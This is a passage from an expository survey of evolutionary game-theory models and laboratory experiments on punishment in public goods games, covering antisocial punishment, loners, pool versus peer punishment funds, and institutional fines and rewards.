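*Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025) came closer to testing how punishment changes over time. Its experiments used chains of groups, each with 10 undergraduates who played 10 anonymous rounds and could exchange written messages and punish defection. In one experiment, each group left written advice that the experimenters read aloud to the next. In the other, some members stayed on and joined the next group. Punishment became effective only if enough participants chose it, which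 resembles the barrier in the models. Coordinated punishment developed over successive groups, and this depended strongly on the price of punishing, which ranged from nothing to five cents. But the participants could discuss what to do, whereas the first punishers in the models have to act alone.

Hauert and colleagues also cite an experiment on voluntary participation by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in which players could choose between a public goods game with punishment and one without. Most came to prefer the game with punishment, but usually only after a few rounds. In the model, by contrast, loners avoid the public goods game altogether, and punishers spread while defectors are absent. The players in the experiment moved towards a group that already had the means to punish, where a contributor could expect to meet fewer defectors.

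## What happens when anyone can punish anyone

The voluntary game in which punishers prevail 72% of the time has four hand-picked strategies. Two of them contribute, so even without selection a population would spend half its time cooperating. Only contributors can punish, so defectors and loners cannot retaliate. García and Traulsen call such a set biased because it leaves out strategies that are just as simple as the ones it contains. For example, a defector who fines cooperators needs no more skill or information than a cooperator who fines defectors.

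Some people punish cooperators, which economists call antisocial punishment; punishing defectors is called prosocial punishment. If a model excludes antisocial punishment, its finding that punishment promotes cooperation may simply result from that exclusion.

### The full set of 24 strategies

Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, removed these restrictions. In their model, a strategy specifies whether to cooperate, defect or stay out, and whether to fine each of three groups (cooperators, defectors and loners). This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies, a third of which cooperate. One strategy contributes and fines defectors, like the punishers in the four-strategy game. Another stays out of the game but fines those who contribute.

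They calculated long-run frequencies for groups of 5 in a population of 100, with rare mutations and a selection intensity of 1, ten times that of the running example. To avoid relying on one set of payoffs, they averaged the results over 100,000 random combinations. The multiplication factor r ranged from 1 to 5, the cost of fining from 0 to 5, and the fine from one to five times that cost.

| | No punishment | Only cooperators can punish, and only defectors | All 24 strategies |
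|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 34% | 87% | 34% |
| Defectors | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Loners | 48% | 8% | 37% |

With the full set of strategies, punishment no longer increases cooperation, but it is still common. Strategies that fine cooperators make up 40% of the total, about as much as those that fine defectors (41%) or loners (37%). Cooperation exceeded 50% in fewer than 2% of the combinations. In simulations with mutation rates of 0.001 and 0.01, average cooperation was again 33–34%.

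### Three protected populations

Without punishment, defectors replace cooperators, loners replace defectors, and cooperators replace loners. Each population is therefore vulnerable to one type of newcomer and can protect itself by fining that type. The three most common strategies in the full set do this. They are loners who fine cooperators (22%), cooperators who fine defectors (21%) and defectors who fine loners (20%). Three similar strategies, each fining one additional type, make up another 26%.

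With the payoffs of the running example, the protection works for all three. A single cooperator among 99 loners has nobody to play with, so it receives the loner's payoff of 1. If the loners fine cooperators, the cooperator also pays four fines of 1 and ends up with −3, while each loner spends only about 0.01 per game on fining it. A single loner among defectors who fine loners also ends up with −3, while the defectors earn about 0.

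Players who take the same action but do not fine can replace any of the three protected populations by neutral drift, just as they can replace the punishers in the four-strategy game. The usual cycle then resumes until the population reaches a protected state again.

The result is easy to calculate in a smaller version with six strategies, which are cooperators, defectors and loners who punish nobody, and one protected version of each. Under the strongest form of imitation, where only the sign of a payoff difference matters, a population of N players cooperates for (N + 2)/(3N + 8) of the time in the long run, which is 33% when N is 100. The population reaches each of the three protected states about equally often and stays in each for about the same time.

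Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment in their model is self-interested. It protects whatever strategy is already common, and everyone would earn more if nobody punished. But in a population without punishment, a strategy that started punishing its potential invaders would have an advantage.

This conclusion depends partly on the size of the fines. The average fine in the random combinations was 7.45, while contributing costs 1. The combinations with more than 65% cooperation had an average fine of 0.11, and high cooperation also required a large r. Heavy fines protect all three types so well that drift determines the outcome, which keeps each type's frequency near a third. When fines are too weak to protect anyone, the payoffs of the game itself determine the outcome, and they favour cooperators more when r is high.

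Compulsory games are even less favourable to cooperation. Without loners, eight strategies remain, and the population in Rand and Nowak's calculations spent half its time with defectors who punish nobody and half with defectors who fine cooperators. Prosocial punishers ranked first under weak selection in the three-strategy version of the game, but they do not here. In a mixed population of prosocial punishers and antisocial defectors, each side fines the other. Summed over all 99 mixed compositions, the fines and the costs of fining are the same on both sides and cancel out. This leaves only the summed payoff gap of the game without punishment, which is −42 in the running example and therefore favours the defectors.

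### When loners are out of reach

García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, questioned the assumption that loners take part in punishment. If loners can neither fine others nor be fined, only nine strategies remain: one loner strategy, four kinds of cooperator and four kinds of defector. Cooperation then returns to high levels, even though defectors can still fine cooperators.

Antisocial defectors make little difference because loners, not cooperators, are the main threat to a population of defectors, and defectors now cannot fine loners. Loners likewise cannot keep cooperators out. As in the original four-strategy game, only cooperators can protect themselves against the type that would replace them.

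The effect of each assumption can be separated by starting with the original four strategies and adding one kind of protection at a time. With the strongest form of imitation and a population of 100, the shares are:

| Who can fine whom | Time with everyone contributing |
|---|---|
| Cooperators fine defectors | 96% |
| Cooperators fine defectors, loners fine cooperators | 50% |
| Cooperators fine defectors, defectors fine loners | 49% |
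| All three | 33% |

Allowing loners to punish and allowing defectors to punish loners each cut cooperation to about half. If neither is possible, the nine-strategy set gives the same 96% cooperation as the original four. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether punishment is possible between participants and loners, and much less on whether defectors can punish cooperators.

García and Traulsen compared the three sets of strategies in 2025 for different population and group sizes, with r = 3, a selection intensity of 1, and a fine that cost the punisher as much as the person fined. Under strong selection, the sets with four and nine strategies gave the same level of cooperation, but cooperation collapsed with 24 strategies, the set that includes all three kinds of protection. For a population of 20, the calculation used in the table gives 86% cooperation with four or nine strategies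 and 32% with 24. As the population grows, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches one third.

They propose three principles for choosing strategies. A model should include all strategies that are equally demanding to carry out, so that the modeller does not favour one kind of behaviour. It should specify the interaction, including who can observe and reach whom. It should also be connected to well-established observations.

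The first principle alone would favour the 24 strategies, but the second can justify removing some. In a group hunt, for example, a person who stayed at home cannot see who made an effort and so has no basis for punishing anyone. Whether the hunters can punish the person at home depends on the situation. In *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment*, Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023) give the example of Britain leaving the European Union. The remaining members could respond with sanctions or trade restrictions, so the nine-strategy set does not fit that case.

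García and Traulsen argue against leaving a strategy out of a model just because it is rare, since it may still open or close a path from one common state to another, as loners do in the four-strategy game.

### Which strategies can mutate into which

All these calculations assume that a mutant is equally likely to have any of the other strategies. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* instead tests mutations that change only one of the four choices that define each of the 24 strategies. Each strategy then has five possible mutants instead of 23. For example, a defector who punishes nobody can become a cooperator or a loner who punishes nobody, or remain a defector and start punishing one of the three types.

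When all mutations are equally likely, the population spends more than 60% of the time in the three basic protected strategies. When mutations change one choice at a time, plain loners, who punish nobody, become one of the three most common strategies, along with cooperators who fine defectors and loners who fine cooperators. One reason is that a plain defector can no longer turn directly into a loner who fines cooperators, which would take two changes, so the loners who replace plain defectors are more often plain loners. Plain loners, in turn, cannot directly produce cooperators who fine defectors.

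The paper also returns to the four-strategy game and makes loners less likely to try another strategy, as cautious people might be. Under the strongest form of imitation, a population of 100 has loners more than half the time if mutations from loner to another strategy are over 53 times rarer than other mutations. Researchers seldom have direct evidence on which mutations are realistic.

### Do loners punish cooperators?

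In Rand and Nowak's model, loners account for about four fifths of the strategies that punish cooperators. Most laboratory games do not let people opt out, so Rand and Nowak suggested that some apparent defectors in those games are really loners who cannot leave. If so, people who opt out when they can should contribute little when they have to play, and should be more inclined to punish high contributors.

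They tested both online in groups of four, with a multiplication factor of 2. Participants received 40 cents and could either play or take a fixed 50 cents instead. They then played a compulsory game with new partners before learning the result of the first.

In the first experiment, 32% of the 73 participants who had the choice opted out. When the game was compulsory, those who had opted out contributed about 20 of their 40 cents, while the others contributed about 30. Another 51 people played only the compulsory game and contributed about as much on average as the 73, so having the choice first does not seem to have changed how people played.

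The second experiment had 196 participants and added punishment to the compulsory game. People could pay 4 cents to take 12 from another player, or 8 to take 24. Those who had opted out spent significantly more than other participants on punishing people who contributed everything, even after controlling for their own contributions. They punished people who contributed nothing about as much as others did. This only partly fits the model, in which the most common loner strategy punishes cooperators but not defectors.

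Pancotto and colleagues repeated the test in person with 236 people from several Italian towns. They confirmed the first prediction but not the second. In the compulsory game with punishment, loners contributed 24 of 40 tokens and the others contributed 28. However, low contributors were the ones who punished high contributors. Loners punished little when they could stay out, and showed no special tendency to punish high contributors when they had to play.

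The Italian result weakens the claim that loners are behind antisocial punishment but does not refute it. Only 38 people opted out of the voluntary game with punishment, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Opting out also paid 40 tokens, the same as each player would earn in a group where nobody contributed, whereas loners in the model must earn more than that. Rand and Nowak's participants earned 10 cents more by opting out than they would have in such a group. Different kinds of people may therefore have counted as loners in the two experiments.

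Neither experiment tests the long-run frequencies in the model. Rand and Nowak explain the results by assuming that people bring habits from voluntary interactions into the laboratory, but they acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

### Punishment in 16 cities

The largest comparison of antisocial punishment is *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), in which 1,120 students in 16 cities played the same compulsory game. The payoffs and the price of punishment were the same as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, but groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Players did not learn who had punished them. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities.

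| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of these, and made no significant difference in the other five. The cities differed little in how harshly people punished those who gave less than they did, but greatly in how harshly they punished those who gave as much or more. Where this antisocial punishment was stronger, contributions were lower, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

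Revenge explains part of the punishment of high contributors. Players who had been fined in one round punished high contributors more in the next, perhaps because they suspected high contributors of fining them. But revenge cannot explain punishment in the first round, before anyone had been fined. Rand and Nowak reanalysed first-round decisions and found that in five of the cities, people did not punish lower contributors significantly more often than equal or higher ones.

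Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weaker rule of law and greater tolerance of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The study had only one group of students per city, so these correlations cannot show what causes the difference. Rand and Nowak suggest that public goods are less productive where the rule of law is weak. In their model, this means a lower r, which leads to more antisocial punishment.

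Neither model in the dispute over strategies fully matches the experimental data. In the 24-strategy model, antisocial punishment is common but mostly carried out by loners, whereas in the Italian experiment it came from low contributors. In the nine-strategy model, defectors can punish cooperators but almost never do. Under the strongest form of imitation, defectors who punish cooperators take up about 0.02% of the time in a population of 100. The nine-strategy model therefore restores cooperation but does not explain the antisocial punishment by students in Muscat and Athens.

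### Conditions that favour prosocial punishment

Reputation can change the result even when players can still opt out as loners. Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021), in *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game*, let players base their behaviour on the reputations of others. Reputation and punishment reinforced each other, provided that loners did not have a worse reputation than defectors. Antisocial punishment almost disappeared, and players needed much less prosocial punishment. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, found that coordinated punishment can emerge among individuals, but that antisocial and opportunistic strategies limit its stability.

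In *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, Salahshour (2021) found that prosocial punishers can win without loners or reputation. In this compulsory game, cooperators can pay into a fund that punishes defectors, and defectors can pay into one that punishes cooperators. Each fund multiplies its contributions and reserves part of the money for punishing people who take the same action as its supporters but do not pay into it, which removes the weakness that ends the protected populations in the other models.

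Suppose that all nine members of a group contribute to the public good and pay 1 each into the prosocial fund, which multiplies payments by 5 and uses half of the money to punish cooperators who do not pay. If one member stops paying, the other eight still provide 40, so the fund takes 20 from that member, who has saved only 1. The fund also takes 20 from a member who switches to plain defection instead. The antisocial fund protects a group of punishing defectors in exactly the same way, so either kind of punishment can be stable.

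Salahshour started very large populations with all four strategies equally common. If both the public good and the funds were productive enough, prosocial punishers took over. If only the funds were productive, antisocial punishers did. If the funds were unproductive, nobody punished, and people cooperated only when r was close to the group size of nine. Punishment also failed to spread when the funds reserved almost nothing for those who did not pay, or almost everything. It spread more easily if the funds returned unspent money to the people who had paid in. These results are for one starting mixture, and a population that starts with mostly antisocial punishers could remain that way even when the public good is productive.

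## Punishment funds paid for in advance

Salahshour's funds collect money for punishment from many players, which game theorists call pool punishment. In the usual version, players pay before the game, when they do not yet know whether anyone will defect. A pool punisher contributes c to the public good and also pays a fee G into the fund. After the game, each defector pays a fine of B for every pool punisher in the group. If k members contribute, the payoffs are

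payoff of a defector = rkc/n − B × (number of pool punishers in the group)

payoff of a cooperator = rkc/n − c

payoff of a pool punisher = rkc/n − c − G

The fund can also fine second-order free riders, in which case cooperators who have not paid the fee lose the same amount as defectors.

In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) compare the fee to paying towards a police force, whereas peer punishers take the law into their own hands. They point to communities that pay for their own enforcement to protect mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries.

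The next table compares the two kinds of punishment in the running example. The fee, the fund's fine per pool punisher, the peer punisher's fine and the cost of imposing it are all 0.7. The first group has two punishers, one cooperator and two defectors, and the second has two punishers and three cooperators.

| Payoff | Peer punishment | Fund that fines defectors | Fund that also fines non-payers |
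|---|---|---|---|
| Two defectors: defector | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two defectors: cooperator | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Two defectors: punisher | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No defectors: cooperator | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| No defectors: punisher | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Punishers pay the same fee into a fund however many defectors there are, so a fund is cheaper than peer punishment when there are several defectors, but punishers still pay when there are none. If everyone pays into it, each player earns 1.3 instead of 2. But the fee lets players see who supports punishment even in a group without defectors, where peer punishers look the same as other cooperators.

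### Five strategies in competition

Sigmund and colleagues studied cooperators, defectors, loners, peer punishers and pool punishers in a population of 100. They used the values above, with groups of five, r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1. Their game differs from the running example in that a contribution benefits only the other participants, so contributors lose the full 1. For rare mutations and the strongest form of imitation, they derived exact long-run shares for the voluntary game:

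| Punishment available | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Pool punishers | Peer punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 50% | – | – |
| Fund, fining defectors only | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% | – |
| Fund, also fining non-payers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Peer punishment | 2% | 2% | 2% | – | 94% |
| Both, without second-order fines | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.3% | 95% |
| Both, with second-order fines | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

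With peer punishment alone, fining second-order free riders has no effect, much as in the earlier model. In the compulsory game, defectors take over in every case.

The difference between the two kinds of punishment comes from how easily cooperators can replace the punishers:

| Change of the whole population | Probability per mutant |
|---|---|
| Cooperators to defectors | 1 |
| Defectors to loners | 1 |
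| Loners to cooperators, pool punishers or peer punishers | 1/2 each |
| Peer punishers to cooperators, or the reverse | 1/100 |
| Pool punishers to cooperators or peer punishers, if the fund fines defectors only | 1 |
| Pool punishers to cooperators or peer punishers, if it also fines non-payers | 0 |

All three kinds of contributor can replace loners equally well. A single contributor among loners has no advantage, so its strategy is as likely to disappear as to gain a second player. Once there are two, contributors earn more than loners. For pool punishers, this requires (r − 1)c − G > σ, so the fee G must be below 1 in this example.

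When pool punishers have taken over and the fund fines only defectors, a lone cooperator earns 2 while everyone else earns 1.3, so others copy it and the fund disappears. Defectors then replace the cooperators, and the cycle continues. A lone cooperator among peer punishers has no such advantage and takes over only by neutral drift, so it takes about 100 times as many cooperator mutants, on average, to displace peer punishers.

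If the fund also imposes second-order fines on players who don't pay into it, a lone cooperator among 99 pool punishers pays four fines of 0.7 and ends up with −0.8. A lone peer punisher does no better, because it hasn't paid the fee. A lone defector fails with or without second-order fines. So no single mutant can take over from the pool punishers, and they eventually replace every other strategy, including the peer punishers, who would have earned 2 each. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

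Simulations with more frequent mutations gave similar results. Mutation rates of about 0.01 destroyed cooperation among peer punishers and left loners in the majority, whereas a fund with second-order fines survived much higher rates. But the model allows only contributors to punish, so it leaves out the antisocial punishment that undermined cooperation in the 24-strategy model. It also omits who sets up the fund and who controls those who run it.

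### Weaker selection and compulsory games

At the running example's selection intensity of 0.1, pool punishers do not need the option to stay out. The next table applies the full formula for fixation probabilities to that example, in which contributors share in their own contribution. The fee and the fine are still 0.7, and there are no peer punishers.

| Game | Who pays fines | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Pool punishers |
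|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Defectors | 7% | 90% | – | 3% |
| Compulsory | Defectors and non-payers | 0% | 5% | – | 95% |
| Voluntary | Defectors | 44% | 19% | 28% | 9% |
| Voluntary | Defectors and non-payers | 5% | 2% | 6% | 87% |

With second-order fines, the option to stay out reduces the pool punishers' share. They earn only 0.3 more than loners, so loners sometimes replace them.

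The compulsory result differs from that of Sigmund and colleagues because their contributors get nothing back. When the fund fines non-payers, pool punishers are more common than defectors in the compulsory game if

B × N(n − 1)/2 > (N − 1)G − S

where S is again the summed payoff gap between cooperators and defectors. The left side is 140 in both games. In the running example, S is −42 and the right side is 111, so pool punishers prevail. In the game of Sigmund and colleagues, S is −102 and the right side is 171, so defectors prevail. A fine above 0.86 per pool punisher would reverse their result.

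Under strong selection, however, a compulsory population could take a very long time to reach this state. Pool punishers in the running example earn more than defectors only once there are 40 of them. At β = 1, a lone pool punisher among defectors succeeds about once in 40 billion attempts, so a population of defectors would in practice keep defecting. In the voluntary game, loners let pool punishers avoid this barrier, as they do for peer punishers.

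### Funds in large groups

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, changed two features of the fund that seem unrealistic in large communities. In the earlier model, fines grow with the number of people who pay into the fund, and each payer pays the full fee however many others contribute to it. In their model, the fund operates only if a minimum number of group members pay. Fines are then fixed, and the payers share the fund's cost. The game is compulsory, and contributors again get nothing back from their own contribution.

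In one example, groups have 50 members and the fund needs at least 10 payers. The full fee is 1.5, but it falls to 0.3 if all 50 pay. In an infinite population, universal payment is stable if the shared fee of 0.3 is less than the fine for cooperators who do not pay, and the shared fee plus the contribution of 1 is less than the fine for defectors. Fines of 0.6 and 3, respectively, meet these conditions.

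Universal defection is also stable, so the fund needs a critical mass of supporters. For the fund to last, slightly more than 20% of the population must pay into it if everyone else defects, and about 50% must pay if everyone else cooperates without paying. Replacing defectors with cooperators can therefore destroy the fund, because cooperators are fined less than defectors and displace the payers more easily. Once there are too few payers, the few remaining defectors spread.

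Population size made the most difference when the fine for non-paying cooperators was only 0.15, half the shared fee. In an infinite population, cooperators replace the payers, the fund collapses and defectors take over. In simulations of 100 to 20,000 individuals that started with half the population paying, cooperators often took over instead, because the fund can make defectors so rare while it operates that chance eliminates the last of them. Cooperators took over more often when there were few of them at the start, presumably because the fund then lasted longer.

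Ishikawa and Fontanari used finite-size scaling, a method from statistical physics, to estimate what happens in larger populations. When they multiplied the starting share of cooperators by N^0.15, where N is the population size, the results for all population sizes fell on a single curve. If cooperators start with a share of 0.2/N^0.15, they are almost certain to take over at any population size. This share is 10% for a population of 100, 5% for 10,000 and 2.5% for a million, though the last figure is extrapolated far beyond the simulations.

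The exponent comes from simulations with one set of payoffs and no mutation. Ishikawa and Fontanari do not consider the result a robust route to cooperation, because a single new defector could invade the all-cooperator population.

### Students choose between punishment systems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, tested the prediction that a fund will prevail only if it fines non-payers. They divided 238 first-year students at universities in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, which played 50 rounds for money after 25 practice rounds. Each round, students chose between a game without punishment, one with peer punishment, one with a fund, and staying out for a payoff of 0.5 units. Group members who chose the same game then played it together.

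A contribution cost 1 unit and gave the other participants 3 units to share. A peer punisher paid 0.5 to fine a defector 1. The fund charged a fee of 0.5, and its fine was 1 multiplied by the number of people who had paid the fee. In nine groups the fund fined only defectors, and in the other nine it also fined contributors who had not paid the fee.

| | Fund fines defectors only | Fund also fines non-payers |
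|---|---|---|
| Chose the fund in round 1 | 31% | 36% |
| Chose the fund in round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Chose peer punishment in round 1 | 56% | 55% |
| Chose peer punishment in round 50 | 48% | 33% |
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Decisions to contribute, all rounds | 49% | 88% |

The students began with similar preferences in both conditions and then moved in opposite directions. As in the model, students rarely paid the fee when the fund fined only defectors, even though they had chosen the game with the fund. They paid in 54 of 1,149 decisions, compared with 3,155 of 3,174 when the fund also fined non-payers.

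Peer punishment lasted better than the model predicts when the fund fined non-payers. Students chose to punish in only 9% of decisions in the peer-punishment game, although some contributors may have had nobody to punish. This was enough to keep defection in that game to 16%. Punishers earned about 1 unit less per round than contributors who did not punish, so second-order free riding was profitable, but it did not cause peer punishment to collapse within 50 rounds.

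The fund was also less inefficient than expected. With full cooperation, players would earn 2 units under peer punishment and 1.5 with the fund. In the groups where the fund fined non-payers, they actually earned about 1.49 under peer punishment and 1.46 with the fund, not counting the 3 units that everyone received each round.

After each round, the students saw what every strategy had earned and had 15 seconds to choose again. About 71% of their switches were to a strategy that had just earned more than their own. This is consistent with imitation but does not prove it on its own, as in the earlier experiment on strategy updating.

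### When both kinds of punishment are available in one game

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, studied 20 groups of five. Six groups could use only peer punishment, six only a fund, and eight both in the same game. Players could stay out for €0.40 or take part and decide whether to contribute €0.50, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and divided among all participants. Peer punishers paid €0.50 for each person they fined, and supporters of the fund paid a single tax of €0.50. The fine was €1 per punisher in both cases.

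After two practice games, the groups played 25 rounds. Second-order free riders paid no fines in the first 10 rounds but did in the last 15. In the eight groups with both options, this change increased the use of the fund and nearly eliminated peer punishment. In the last 10 rounds, a majority of the group paid the tax 87.5% of the time on average, and no group had three or more players use peer punishment in the same round.

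Practice may have contributed to the change, since the second-order fines always came later in the game, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The six groups with only peer punishment followed the same schedule, and their cooperation and earnings did not change significantly. Contrary to the model, players with both options used the fund slightly more than peer punishment even before the second-order fines began.

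In the groups that had only the fund, second-order fines increased cooperation but reduced average earnings by about a third, to roughly €0.51 per round. Each player would have earned €1.05 if everyone had contributed and nobody had paid for punishment. Traulsen and colleagues note that these groups would have done better to give up the fund for peer punishment. However, a player who stopped paying into the fund while the others continued would have saved €0.50 but faced up to four fines of €1.

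### Moving to a fund or voting for it

The loss of efficiency depends on how a fund charges its supporters. In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) used nearly the same public goods game but let taxpayers share most of the fund's cost. One taxpayer was enough to establish the fund. If all five group members paid, the tax was €0.15 each, and everyone could earn €0.90. Fining tax evaders as well as defectors raised contributions from 61% to 97% and average earnings from €0.63 to €0.86.

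After trying both versions of the fund, the 125 students in this experiment chose between them for a final 15 rounds. In 10 groups, each player could switch versions every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. In the other 15 groups, everyone used the version chosen by majority vote at the start.

In the first round, at least half the members chose second-order fines in only two of the 10 groups in which players could move, although all 10 groups had earned more with these fines before. Of the 15 voting groups, 12 chose second-order fines. Over all 15 rounds, 36% of the players who could move were under a fund with second-order fines, compared with 80% of those who had voted. Players who could move earned an average of €0.64, compared with €0.86 for those who had voted.

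Players who could move learned over time to prefer second-order fines, whose share rose from 20% in the first five rounds to 55% in the last five. In questionnaires, they said they had hoped everyone would play fairly without a fund. Unlike moving, the vote bound the whole group and lasted for all 15 rounds, and the experiment cannot show which difference mattered more. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that players may have taken a longer view because the decision was permanent, or accepted limits on themselves because the same limits applied to the others.

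*Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* (2022) models individuals who choose for or against a costly punishment institution, either by moving or by voting. They have limited memory and information, and learn from their own experience and from observing others. In the model, such institutions can spread and promote cooperation, but they are at risk when the people who decide together are not the same as those who share the public good. For example, if several groups share a resource and each decides separately, a group that rejects the institution avoids its cost and still benefits from enforcement elsewhere. Existing experiments largely confirmed the model's main results.

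## Fines and rewards from an outside institution

Punishers and people who pay into a fund can die out when other strategies earn more. Theorists usually assume that an outside institution, such as a government or an international body, takes no part in the game and cannot be replaced through imitation, so it keeps fining or rewarding players whatever strategies they use. Most models don't specify where the institution's money comes from. Duong and Han (2021) point out in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* that funding it is itself a social dilemma.

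### A constant added to the payoff gap

Suppose the institution takes a fixed amount θ from every defector in each game, or gives the same amount to every cooperator. Both raise cooperators' payoff relative to defectors' by θ, whatever the composition of the population. In the running example,

f_C − f_D = θ − 0.424

Any fine or reward above 0.424 therefore makes selection favour cooperation. A peer punisher's fine of 1 protects cooperators only once there are 11 punishers, whereas an institution's fine of 0.43 does so even when there is only one cooperator.

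The payoff gap is still constant, so the earlier formula for rare mutations becomes

time with full cooperation = 1/(1 + exp[−β(N − 1)(θ − 0.424)])

Duong and Han turn this around to find the smallest incentive that gives a required share ω of time with full cooperation:

θ = 0.424 + ln[ω/(1 − ω)]/(β(N − 1))

At β = 0.1, the population cooperates 90% of the time if θ is 0.646 and 99% of the time if it is 0.888. Weaker selection calls for larger incentives. A level of 90% takes an incentive of 2.64 at β = 0.01 but only 0.446 at β = 1. (The article's text says that the required incentive rises with β for levels above one half, but its formula gives the opposite.)

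The same method works when the payoff gap varies with the number of cooperators, if the constant gap is replaced by the average over all mixed compositions. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025) applies it to the game in which groups contribute to avoid a collective loss. In the paper's example, groups of five come from a population of 20, two contributors are enough to avoid the loss, and each contributes a tenth of their endowment. If failure brings a 30% risk of losing everything, the average gap is −0.053, so an incentive above 0.053 makes full cooperation more common than full defection. At a risk of 70%, the average gap is positive, so no incentive is necessary.

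### Rewards cost more as they succeed

Fines and rewards of the same size have the same effect on strategies but very different costs. Suppose that changing a player's payoff by 1 costs the institution 1. When all 100 people in the running example cooperate, a reward of 0.646 costs it 64.6 per update, while a fine of 0.646 costs it nothing because there is nobody to fine. When all of them defect, the costs are reversed. With rare mutations, the long-run averages are:

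| Time with full cooperation | Fine or reward needed | Average cost of rewards per update | Average cost of fines per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.424 | 21 | 21 |
| 90% | 0.646 | 58 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 0.888 | 88 | 0.9 |

With a higher target for cooperation, rewards cost the institution more and fines cost it less, even though each fine is larger. If mutations are frequent, fines cost more than the table shows because new defectors keep appearing.

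### Small penalties when people can stay out

An institution may have a fixed budget for each game instead of a fixed fine. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012) studied this case in an infinite population in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*. Their main example uses groups of five with r = 3 and c = 1, but contributors get nothing back from their own contribution.

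The institution sets aside an amount I for each participant. If it punishes, it divides the total into equal fines for the defectors. A lone defector in a group of five loses 5I, but if all five defect, each loses I. If it rewards, it divides the total equally among the cooperators.

In the compulsory game, penalties make full cooperation stable once 5I exceeds the cost of contributing, which happens when I is above 0.2. Full defection remains stable until I exceeds 1, because the defectors share the penalty. Between these values, the outcome depends on how many people cooperate at the start. At I = 0.25, for example, cooperation takes over only if about 89% do. With rewards, a lone cooperator receives the whole reward, so cooperation begins to spread once I exceeds 0.2, but everyone cooperates only if I exceeds 1. Between these values, cooperators and defectors coexist.

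Sasaki and colleagues then let people stay out and earn nothing, and charged participants an entry fee of 0.5. The outcomes are:

| Budget per participant (I) | Penalties, compulsory | Penalties, optional | Rewards, compulsory | Rewards, optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Defection | Mostly staying out | Defection | Mostly staying out |
| 0.2 to 0.28 | Depends on the start | Full cooperation | Stable mixture | Mostly staying out |
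| 0.28 to 1 | Depends on the start | Full cooperation | Stable mixture | Stable mixture |
| Above 1 | Full cooperation | Full cooperation | Full cooperation | Full cooperation |

When participation is optional, penalties need only a fifth of the budget. The entry fee makes staying out better than playing among defectors, which sets off the same cycle as in the game with loners. Occasional random changes eventually bring the population close enough to full cooperation for the penalties to keep it there. *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (Sasaki, 2013) classified all the model's possible dynamics and confirmed that penalties which make full cooperation stable also establish it in the long run.

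The penalties are small only when measured as a budget per participant. At I = 0.2, a lone defector loses 1, which is all it saved by not contributing. The advantage of optional participation also depends on defectors sharing the penalty. When Sasaki and colleagues instead fined each defector a fixed amount, the same fine was enough whether or not participation was optional.

They also considered participants who pay for the institution through a higher entry fee. Average payoffs are then highest when the budget is just above 0.2, since a larger one costs more without adding any cooperation. If the institution returns the money whenever nobody defects, a generous budget does no harm. (An institution can also pay people to enter, as in Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, where part of its budget rewards joining an agreement.)

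These results are for an infinite population, where full cooperation lasts once reached. In a population of 100, chance makes it less secure. If contributors share in their own contribution, as in the running example, Sasaki and colleagues' thresholds fall from 0.2 and 1 to 0.08 and 0.4. With a budget of 0.1, defectors do worse than cooperators only while there are fewer than about 11 defectors, and under weak selection chance can easily produce that many.

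For the compulsory game in a finite population, we can work out whether cooperation or defection is more common in the long run by counting groups, as in the theorem about fully cooperating groups. Summed over the 99 mixed compositions, penalties take 227 × I from a defector, and rewards give a cooperator the same amount. Either incentive therefore makes cooperation more common than defection if 227 × I exceeds 42, which means I must exceed 0.185. Penalties create a tipping point and rewards create a stable mixture, but with rare mutations the population spends the same share of time cooperating under both.

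### The cost of steering a finite population

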